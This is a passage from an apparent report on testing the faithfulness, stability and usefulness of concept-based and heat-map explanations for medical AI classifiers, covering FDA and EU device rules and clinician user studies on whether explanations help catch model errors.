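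Results should be reported for each concept, because a good average could easily hide a bad result for one concept, such as "ruler". *ConceptSMILE* (2026) measured faithfulness on several sets of medical images and found that it varied strongly by concept. One type of explanation did better for lesions in several datasets, and another gave particularly consistent results for blood vessels.

Random controls can also show that a test is unreliable. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* scored heat maps by how well a chest X-ray classifier recovered its prediction from the regions that each map ranked highest. Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random map. The measure's ranking of the maps also conflicted with another measure and with how focused the maps looked, so the researchers advised caution about using it.

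### Coverage

Coverage for one input is the relevance on labelled concepts divided by the relevance on all concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

C(x) = Σ |R(k)| over labelled units / Σ |R(k)| over all units

The signs of the contributions affect how much of a score a provider can claim to have explained. Suppose a second photograph also has a melanoma score of 3. "Blue-white veil" contributes 2 and "ruler" 0.5, while two unlabelled units contribute 1.5 and −1. The labelled concepts add up to 2.5, so a provider could claim to have explained 83% of the score. But the total relevance ignoring signs is 5, which puts coverage at 50%. The unlabelled units partly cancel out in this photograph but may not in the next.

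A provider could also inflate coverage by counting labelled units, since a network may have hundreds that hardly affect the output. For a useful filing, the provider would set the similarity threshold for labels in advance, show how coverage varies between photographs and flag the diagnoses with the lowest coverage for human review.

An explanation can account for most of a model's activity without identifying the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial network activity from 3,200 known features and tested whether four kinds of sparse autoencoder could find them. In the more realistic version, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

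Nearly all the features found were among the most common. This is worrying for safety because a spurious concept can be dangerous even if it is rare in the data.

Some developers build networks whose outputs are exact sums of concept contributions. *FaCT* (2025) does this for the score an image classifier gives each category. The contributions then account for the whole score, but someone must still check that the concept called "wheel" responds to wheels.

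### Stability

If a developer builds an inventory twice from the same network, images and settings, the results should be identical unless the method involves random choices. Sparse autoencoders involve them because their training starts from random values. Korznikov and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that the results depend heavily on those values and on the settings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility", meaning that two autoencoders can do their job equally well and still produce different concept inventories.

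A simple measure is the number of concepts found in both runs divided by the number found in either. If one run finds 60 concepts, another finds 50, and they share 44, the result is 44/66, or 0.67. An assessor would want to know which 22 concepts appeared in only one run, and whether any of them was spurious.

The developer should also repeat the exercise with a different set of example images, known as a probe dataset. The network has not changed, so a unit labelled "ruler" using one hospital's photographs should keep that label when tested with another's. If the label changes to "straight edge", the first one was too narrow.

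Relevance maps are harder to judge this way, because different patients may give the network good reason to rely on different evidence. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared Grad-CAM heat maps at the US hospital that supplied the training data with maps at Stanford and in Hanoi. For one of the two networks, the maps' concentration on the chest did not change when averaged over all findings. But it fell for five of the six comparable findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. These changes did not show in the average because the hospitals had different mixes of findings.

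Finally, the developer makes changes to the input that should not matter, such as mirroring a photograph or brightening it slightly. If the diagnosis stays the same, the leading concepts should too. A bank could add one euro to an applicant's income and check that "recent missed payments" is still the main reason for refusal. Poeta and colleagues write that concept-based explanations are more stable under such changes than ordinary ones, but they cite only one study, so a provider should not assume it.

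### The randomised control

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known control for heat maps, also called saliency maps, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples. A heat map that stays the same after either change can't be describing what the original network learned.

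Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any information about the network. People had probably found these maps convincing because they outlined the object neatly.

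*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the failed methods with a good argument that the choice of task can distort the result. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both outline it. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise does very well on the randomisation test, because a random map changes completely every time. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, a faithful map shouldn't highlight it before or after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance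 propagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and checked how the output changed.

Two of these researchers later worked on SemanticLens, which relies on relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their argument is still sound, and neither reply disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. A developer should use the control to reject a map that barely changes, but should not prefer one map over another because it changes more.

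An explanation method can also pass this test and still be of little use. Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of their two networks and compared the new Grad-CAM maps with the old ones. The maps had almost no correlation for the first network (0.03) and a slightly negative correlation for the second (−0.125). Both networks' maps therefore passed, but they were nearly useless for finding mistakes.

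The idea has since been applied to concept inventories. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, trained on language models, with versions in which they fixed important parts at random values or kept them close to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing a feature changes the model's behaviour as intended. One of the restricted versions could still adjust its directions to some extent, so the comparison slightly favours the baselines. Even so, an interpretability score of 0.90 reported without a random baseline is very little evidence that an explanation is true of the model.

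As the opposite control, a developer can plant a concept and check whether the method finds it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on artificial signals and studied whether explanations, including concept-based ones, would reveal those signals to a user who didn't know about them. The results were discouraging. The maker of a skin classifier could run a similar test by training a copy on melanoma photographs with a small green dot in the corner, then giving it to a colleague who doesn't know about the dot. If the colleague's concept inventory doesn't include the dot, "we found no other spurious concepts" is weak evidence about the real model.

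### Leakage in bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models need one more test, because *FaCT* lists them among the readable designs that often give unfaithful explanations. The main suspected cause is concept leakage, where a concept's score also carries information about something else. A bottleneck model usually scores "ragged border" on a scale rather than as yes or no, and training rewards any score that improves the diagnosis. The difference between 0.71 and 0.74 might come to indicate that a ruler is present, even though the score is still labeled "ragged border".

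A developer can test for leakage by replacing the model's concept scores with dermatologists' yes-or-no answers. If accuracy falls sharply, the scores probably carried information beyond the concepts, though accuracy could also fall because a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how ragged the border is. A more specific test is to train a small model to predict from the concept scores whether the photograph contains a ruler, or which hospital it came from. If it predicts much better from the original model's scores than from dermatologists' ratings on the same scale, that information has leaked into the scores.

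### Heat maps and expert outlines

Radiologists can outline a collapsed lung or a tumour, so researchers have often tested heat maps against such outlines. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) did this for collapsed lungs, using a score where 1 is perfect. The best heat-map method scored 0.224. An average of all the experts' outlines, used as the same picture for every patient, scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the heat-map methods. A network trained specifically to draw outlines scored 0.404.

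A larger study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The gap between Grad-CAM and human experts was widest for small findings with complex shapes.

Newer evidence is no more encouraging. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert outline for 520 findings. It did for 57.5% of them with a convolutional network, the older type of image network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Results ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital to 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi.

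These studies measure plausibility, meaning how closely a heat map matches the areas experts outline. A map can score poorly because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. For example, if a network detected collapsed lungs by the tubes doctors use to treat them, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the tubes and score poorly. That map would be valuable to an assessor, so requiring maps to match expert outlines could penalise the most useful ones.

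Chapagai and colleagues therefore tested whether a plausible map means that the diagnosis is right, which is a more practical question. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, across 303,768 decisions per network. Adding this measurement to the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Confidence alone was more useful than the maps for filtering out wrong findings. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by the maps was slightly worse than keeping every finding. The researchers measured only one property of the maps and did not test how radiologists would use them, so some other feature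 might do better.

There is a mathematical reason to expect Grad-CAM to give little help in spotting the convolutional network's mistakes. Summed over the image, the full map behind Grad-CAM is proportional to the score, apart from a constant, so it only shows how the evidence for that score is distributed. A confident mistake comes from strong evidence, which is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct diagnosis. Concept relevance maps also divide up a score, so a map of plausible concepts doesn't prove that the diagnosis is correct.

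### When methods disagree

A bank that runs both LIME and SHAP on a refused application may get a different main reason from each. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows why neither method need be mistaken. Eight popular methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model near one input with a simpler model. They differ in what they count as "near" and in how they measure the error of the approximation.

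The pattern of disagreement also depends on the model. In Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about how much of the evidence lay in the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, and LIME was the outlier. In the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well and Grad-CAM was the outlier.

Regulators could require the provider to choose a method and its settings before seeing the results, justify the choice, and report the ablation test for that method. This would be better than requiring two methods to agree, because two methods can share a flaw. It would also make it harder for the provider to pick whichever explanation looks best, a problem which a later section covers.

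### Can a single explanation tell us anything?

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that just repeats the model's output, and proposes that an explanation should also narrow down what the model could be.

Suppose that a refused applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to some large set of possible models. The refusal rules out every model that would have given her a different score. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

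Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. If this complexity doesn't fall, the remaining models can behave in as many different ways as before, and the applicant has learned nothing substantial about the model used to reject her application.

An explanation might give the slope of the score at her application, meaning how much a small change in each input would raise or lower it. If the model is linear, her score and the slope determine the whole model. But if the model could be any smooth curve, someone could bend any candidate model very slightly around her application so that it has the right slope there, without changing it anywhere else. In that case, nobody can infer from the slope how the bank treats other people, even those who closely resemble her.

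Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP when the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and for ordinary counterfactuals. For example, a bank may truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her with 15% less debt, but if the model can be arbitrarily complicated, this doesn't guarantee approval with 16% less debt.

The same methods become informative when the model is simple enough, for example a decision tree of limited depth. A slope also becomes informative if the provider can guarantee that it is locally stable and that the model has no extremely steep slopes. With E(x) as the explanation for input x, locally stable means that

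‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y within a distance r of the case in question. Here δ limits how quickly the explanation can change. The stability test from earlier in this section provides evidence for such a limit but cannot prove it, because a developer can try only some of the inputs in the region.

Without such additions, Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that current methods for explaining single outputs are suitable for auditing or regulation, including under the AI Act. This goes somewhat further than the proofs. The negative results assume that the model could be almost any function of a very flexible kind, while a developer usually knows a good deal about how smooth or simple the model is. An assessor who can run the model on thousands of cases is also much better placed than an applicant with one letter. The paper has since acquired a milder title,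 *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

The proofs do not cover concept inventories, which describe a network's components. But a relevance map describes a single output, so a provider who files one map for one photograph faces the same objection. Filing maps for many similar photographs, with a measured limit on how much the maps vary, would answer it much better.

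## What medical device regulators ask for and what manufacturers file

To sell a skin classifier in the United States, a company must file a marketing submission with the FDA. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. The FDA's most detailed advice on AI submissions is its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025).

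The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources permitted. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal duties, but the draft draws on the agency's experience of reviewing AI devices, so it is a good guide to what reviewers want.

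### What the FDA draft asks for

Most of FDA (2025)'s labelling recommendations concern data and performance. The labelling should state that the device uses AI, explain what its output means, describe the model's architecture in general terms, and report accuracy for different groups of patients, along with any known limitations. If the device shows a heat map or another visualisation, the labelling should explain that too. The agency also wants to see the user interface, for example in drawings, sample reports or a recorded video.

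The model description is much more detailed. It should be enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model", which means covering the architecture, parameters, training method and data processing. But it doesn't explain what the network has learned, so someone who followed it could build a classifier with the same ruler problem and never find out.

One item on the list, "a description of features", comes closer. In a model that works from chosen measurements, such as the diameter of a lesion, those measurements are the features. For a neural network that works from pixels, the manufacturer could truthfully answer that the network learned its features in training, and attach a diagram of the layers. A concept inventory would be a far better answer, but the draft doesn't ask for one.

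FDA seems to doubt that a complete explanation is possible. It contrasts a simple decision tree with a deep neural network, which users may never completely understand even with full information about its inputs, nodes and weights. FDA therefore asks for user testing. A manufacturer that relies on information such as an on-screen warning to control a risk should show that users can find, understand and act on that information. Such a test could show that dermatologists read a relevance map correctly, but not that the map accurately reflects how the model works.

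FDA's draft also warns that explainability tools can make a model more transparent but "could also significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer has not designed and validated them well for the people who will use them. FDA therefore says manufacturers should validate these tools "through appropriate testing", but the draft does not name a particular test. Ablation and the randomised control would be sensible choices, but a manufacturer might reasonably conclude that a user study was enough. A company that shows no explanation avoids this work, which gives manufacturers some incentive not to provide one.

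FDA's transparency principles are more encouraging because they treat a model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, as part of transparency. However, FDA and its partners recommend sharing the logic only when it is "available and easily understood", so a manufacturer that has never examined its network can say it has none available. Methods such as SemanticLens weaken that excuse, although their results may not count as "easily understood".

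### The ruler in the training data

FDA's draft uses melanoma photographs that include a ruler as its example of confounding, where something irrelevant tends to accompany the disease. FDA warns that the resulting error is especially hard to spot if the validation photographs contain the same confounder.

The draft's main remedy is better test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Testing across sites would probably expose a network that had learned one hospital's lighting, but it could easily miss one that had learned to rely on the ruler, because many clinics use rulers.

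Subgroup analysis could help. FDA recommends separate results by sex, age, race, clinical site, camera brand and other relevant confounding factors. A manufacturer could treat photographs with and without rulers as two subgroups, but someone would first have to identify rulers as a possible confounder, which a concept inventory could make easier.

The draft also recommends testing how well a model performs under foreseeable changes in its input. It notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations and changes in lighting, and gives smartphone skin lesion analysers as a likely case. Pasting a ruler onto a clean photograph, as Dreyer and colleagues did, would fit well with these tests.

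A manufacturer might prefer to have the software reject any photograph that contains a ruler. The draft illustrates the problem with two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. One rejects more photographs as low quality and may appear more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. FDA therefore recommends checking what proportion of images the software rejects and recalculating the results with every rejected image counted as an error. For a ruler filter, the recalculated results could be very poor, because the rejected photographs would include many of the lesions that doctors found suspicious.

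In the agency's view, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it. If an inventory showed that plasters push the classifier towards "not melanoma", mentioning this in the manual would be a weak response. The manufacturer would need to retrain the network, or show by testing that the effect on diagnoses is small.

### Software that escapes device regulation

Some medical software needs no submission at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

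1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

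The fourth criterion gives companies a strong commercial reason to explain their software, because a good enough explanation can help them avoid device regulation. One of the agency's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against this program if it otherwise meets the criteria. That policy no longer applies if the program also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, or if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

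The agency revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a replacement on 29 January. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January version, finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation. The 2022 guidance in effect required software to offer a list of options, but the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The agency still regulates software for urgent decisions, but now justifies this under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician short of time may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation.

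The revision also puts more emphasis on giving clinicians the details that matter to a decision without overloading them. Recommendations should rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

That could be a serious obstacle for neural networks. Suppose a network estimates a patient's risk from her medical record, and a relevance map attributes half of the score to "recent weight loss". Her doctor can see what the network used, but not whether medical evidence supports relying on it so heavily. Covington points out that the guidance does not address AI or proprietary algorithms. A company that relied on a relevance map to satisfy the fourth criterion would be taking a considerable risk.

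The skin classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses medical images. FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images, along with any ordinary photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose, so a phone snapshot of a mole qualifies. The classifier is therefore a device no matter how faithful its explanation is.

The division can produce odd results. The agency would tolerate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a recommended diagnosis, but the software is a regulated device if it analyses the image itself. By the same reasoning, a program that applied a published guideline after a dermatologist ticked "ragged border" and "blue-white veil" might go unregulated. A concept bottleneck model that scored those two concepts from a photograph would be a device, even if it then applied the same guideline.

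### When an update changes the inventory

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. A predetermined change control plan describes intended changes in advance, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new submission for each. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to a device with premarket approval needs no supplementary application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan must include performance requirements for the changed device.

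Suppose the plan for a skin classifier allows retraining on photographs from new hospitals as long as accuracy does not fall. The retrained network meets that condition, but its inventory now includes a new unit that responds to surgical ink. If the plan measures only accuracy, the manufacturer could probably release the update without telling anyone outside the company about that unit. If the plan also limits the effect of spurious concepts, it does not cover an update that exceeds the limit, and the manufacturer has to consider a new submission.

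Such a limit would mean little if it compared the two inventories unit by unit, because retraining can move a concept to a different unit. The manufacturer would also have to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

A limit on behaviour would be easier to enforce. For example, the plan could require that pasting a ruler onto a clean photograph changes the diagnosis in no more than, say, 2% of a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer would still make a new inventory after each update, mainly to find more artefacts for the test set. If clinicians see relevance maps, the plan should cover those too, since an update could change the maps without changing any diagnosis.

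A model that never changes can also perform worse when patients, equipment or other inputs change. FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for these shifts, although it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k). An inventory could make this monitoring more specific. If the classifier responds to rulers, the manufacturer could record how often they appear in each clinic's photographs and investigate when the rate jumps.

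### The European device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not mention explainability. Its general requirements, in Annex I, are that software perform reliably and repeatably, and that manufacturers develop it according to the state of the art, with risk management, verification and validation. The instructions for use must cover the device's purpose, performance and any remaining risks.

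The most promising basis for requesting a concept inventory is in Annex II, on technical documentation, which requires the manufacturer to describe the device's principles of operation and its "mode of action, scientifically demonstrated if necessary". A notified body could fairly argue that a skin classifier's mode of action includes what it responds to in a photograph. FDA similarly calls the model part of an AI device's mechanism of action, but concludes from this that manufacturers should document their data thoroughly.

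Software that informs a diagnosis usually needs approval from a notified body, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. In June 2025 the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national device authorities, published MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act and the EU's medical device laws apply together. It treats the laws as complementary and allows a manufacturer to keep a single set of technical documentation for both. A manufacturer could therefore use one concept inventory as evidence under both.

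In December 2025, as part of a revision of the device regulations, the European Commission proposed moving AI devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead take those requirements into account when it makes further rules under the device regulations. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal. If it passes in this form, a specific duty to make AI devices transparent would depend on those further rules, and manufacturers would have little guidance until the Commission wrote them.

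### What the public summaries disclose

The FDA publishes summaries of most of its authorisation decisions, and the 2025 draft includes an example of a good summary, written for an imaginary device that screens for heart disease. The device uses a neural network to read a ten-second heart trace and report whether the patient needs further tests. The summary gives a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83% in 25,000 patients, with separate results by race, age, hospital and recording machine. It contains no concept-level information about which features of the heart trace the network responds to.

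The evidence for real devices is similar, including for those that show clinicians something like an explanation. OsteoDetect, which the agency authorised in 2018, marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays. The manufacturer checked how well the software detected and located fractures on 1,000 images against the judgement of three hand surgeons, then had 24 clinicians review 200 cases. Paige Prostate, authorised in 2021, marks the spot on a biopsy slide most likely to contain cancer. Sixteen pathologists examined 527 slide images, and their detection of cancer improved by 7.3% on average when they used the software.

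DermaSensor, authorised in 2024, measures how light scatters in a skin lesion. When it recommends further investigation, it also shows a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the reading resembles readings from known cancers. In a study of about 1,000 patients, it recommended investigation for roughly 96% of cancers, but also for almost 80% of harmless lesions.

Koios DS comes closest to a concept-level explanation. It estimates the risk that a breast lesion on an ultrasound image is cancerous and describes the lesion's shape and orientation in radiologists' standard terms. When 15 doctors assessed 900 lesions, their average AUC was 0.83 without the software and 0.87 with it.

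These results are useful, and a patient may well care more about them than about faithfulness. But they come from tests of accuracy, location and clinicians' performance, which cannot show what a network relied on. A radiologist who sees "irregular shape" beside a high risk estimate will naturally take the shape as a reason for the estimate. The software could produce both correctly even if shape had no influence on the estimate. An ablation, or a test on images with an edited shape, would help show whether it did.

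Many summaries omit more basic information. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The summaries left out the study design for 46.7% of the devices, the training sample size for 53.3% and demographic information for 95.5%. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) gave 1,012 devices an average disclosure score of 3.3 on a 17-point scale.

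A summary covers only part of the submission, and manufacturers may leave trade secrets out of it. Agency reviewers may therefore have seen much better evidence than a hospital usually sees when deciding what to buy.

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, has taken a more experimental approach with its AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works through regulatory problems with manufacturers before settling on rules. The pilot began in 2024 and covered explainability, among other subjects. One product in the pilot, Lenus Stratify, predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill. A scheme like this would be a good place to test concept inventories, because the regulator could see what they cost to prepare and whether they reveal anything that ordinary testing misses.

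### Where a concept inventory would fit today

An American manufacturer could file a concept inventory without any new rule, because the FDA's draft already has a place for each piece of evidence.

| Part of the submission | What the agency already wants to know | What the manufacturer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Software description | Which features the model uses | The inventory, its coverage and the number of unlabelled units |
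| Performance testing | Whether results hold across subgroups and foreseeable changes in input | Results with rulers, plasters and other artefacts added or removed |
| Risk management file | Whether users could misunderstand the output, and how performance might change after release | User tests of the relevance maps, and a plan to repeat the artefact tests |
| Labelling | What any visualisation means, and the known limitations | A plain account of the relevance map and of artefacts that still affect diagnoses |

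The inventory would be most useful for the question about confounders, which manufacturers can now answer largely by describing their data. A company can list every hospital, camera and patient group behind its photographs and still not know what the network learned from them. The inventory identifies possible confounders, and the artefact tests show which ones affect the diagnosis.

A concept-level explanation could also matter in a 510(k), where the central question is whether the new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA accepts that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if, among other requirements, it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the older device measures the outline of a lesion and the new one also responds to plasters, a reviewer could reasonably decide that this response raises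 a different question of safety.

The FDA already asks companies to fix their clinical study plans in advance, to stop them from adjusting a model or an analysis to suit the test data. A manufacturer could also fix its label threshold and artefact tests in advance. The agency encourages companies to discuss new validation methods through its Q-Submission programme before filing. A manufacturer could use the programme to ask whether reviewers would accept its tests and what size of ruler effect they would consider too large.

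## Whether explanations help the people who oversee a model

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and the FDA exempts some decision-support software partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. These rules work as intended only if explanations make professionals more likely to notice when the model is wrong. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, are confident that concept bottleneck models can provide such explanations. They argue that if such a model assigns the wrong stage to a tumour, the clinical team "immediately knows not to rely on the AI prediction".

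Trials of explanations measure up to four outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Trust is how willing people are to rely on the model, and confidence is how sure they are of their own decisions. Accuracy is how often those decisions are right. Error detection, which matters most for oversight, is how often people reject the model's wrong outputs.

An explanation can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching a model's errors. Suppose a model that chooses between two diagnoses is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, doctors accept 80 of the correct outputs and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they make 85 correct diagnoses. With an explanation, they accept 86 of the correct outputs but reject only 3 of the wrong ones, so they make 89 correct diagnoses.

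### Dermatologists and melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system similar to the concept bottleneck version of the skin classifier. The system looks for named features, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are typical of the disease. The 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation that named the features and outlined them on the photograph.

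The system's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But trust in the system rose by 17.5%, and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%. Banerji and colleagues cite this study as evidence that clinicians trust concept-based tools more. They are correct about that, but the study doesn't support their claim about spotting mistakes.

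When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without the explanation and 67.9% when they saw it. This difference was not statistically significant either, so the study doesn't prove that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the system's errors. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in agreement of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so any improvement in error detection was probably much smaller than a regulator would hope for.

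The same group later got a better result with a more accurate classifier and a simpler display that showed only the system's highest-confidence explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 photographs each. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

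Part of the gain may have come from following a good model more often. The classifier was 86.5% accurate on its main test set, more accurate than the dermatologists were even with its help. In the 753 pairs of diagnoses used to study eye movements, the dermatologists disagreed with the classifier 109 times before they saw the explanation and 95 times after. Every dermatologist also saw each photograph first without the explanation and then with it, so a second look may have helped. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but randomising the order would have been more convincing.

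### When the model is deliberately biased

A harder test is to give clinicians a model with a known fault. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

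Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations reduced the loss from the biased model by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, much as a relevance map might highlight the ruler in a skin photograph. The clinicians still didn't recover from the fault that the explanations exposed, so more faithful explanations alone would probably not have solved the problem.

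*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive and that verifying outputs is more reliable. The fall supports the claim about verification, but it is weak evidence that transparency can be counterproductive, because accuracy fell further when clinicians saw no explanation.

One possible reason is that clinicians don't turn to the explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) showed 19 intensive-care doctors safe or unsafe AI recommendations for drug doses in a simulated ward. The doctors looked at the AI screen much more often when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times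 in safe ones, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

### Heat maps, reports and concepts

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students, who judged correct and incorrect chest X-ray diagnoses with eight kinds of explanation and with none. Across all of them, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most wrong answers. The participants most liked a box around the suspicious area together with a written report, but even this led to false diagnoses 32% of the time.

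The most encouraging evidence for concepts comes from experiments with lay people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 705 participants to four levels of help. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one experiment and distinguished between two species of sparrow in the other. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

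| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, the groups that saw concepts did not significantly outperform the group that saw only the answer. But for emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the answer. Regulators need this kind of improvement, but it only just reached statistical significance. The researchers report no significant gain of this kind for people who could change the concepts, or for anyone in the sparrow experiment.

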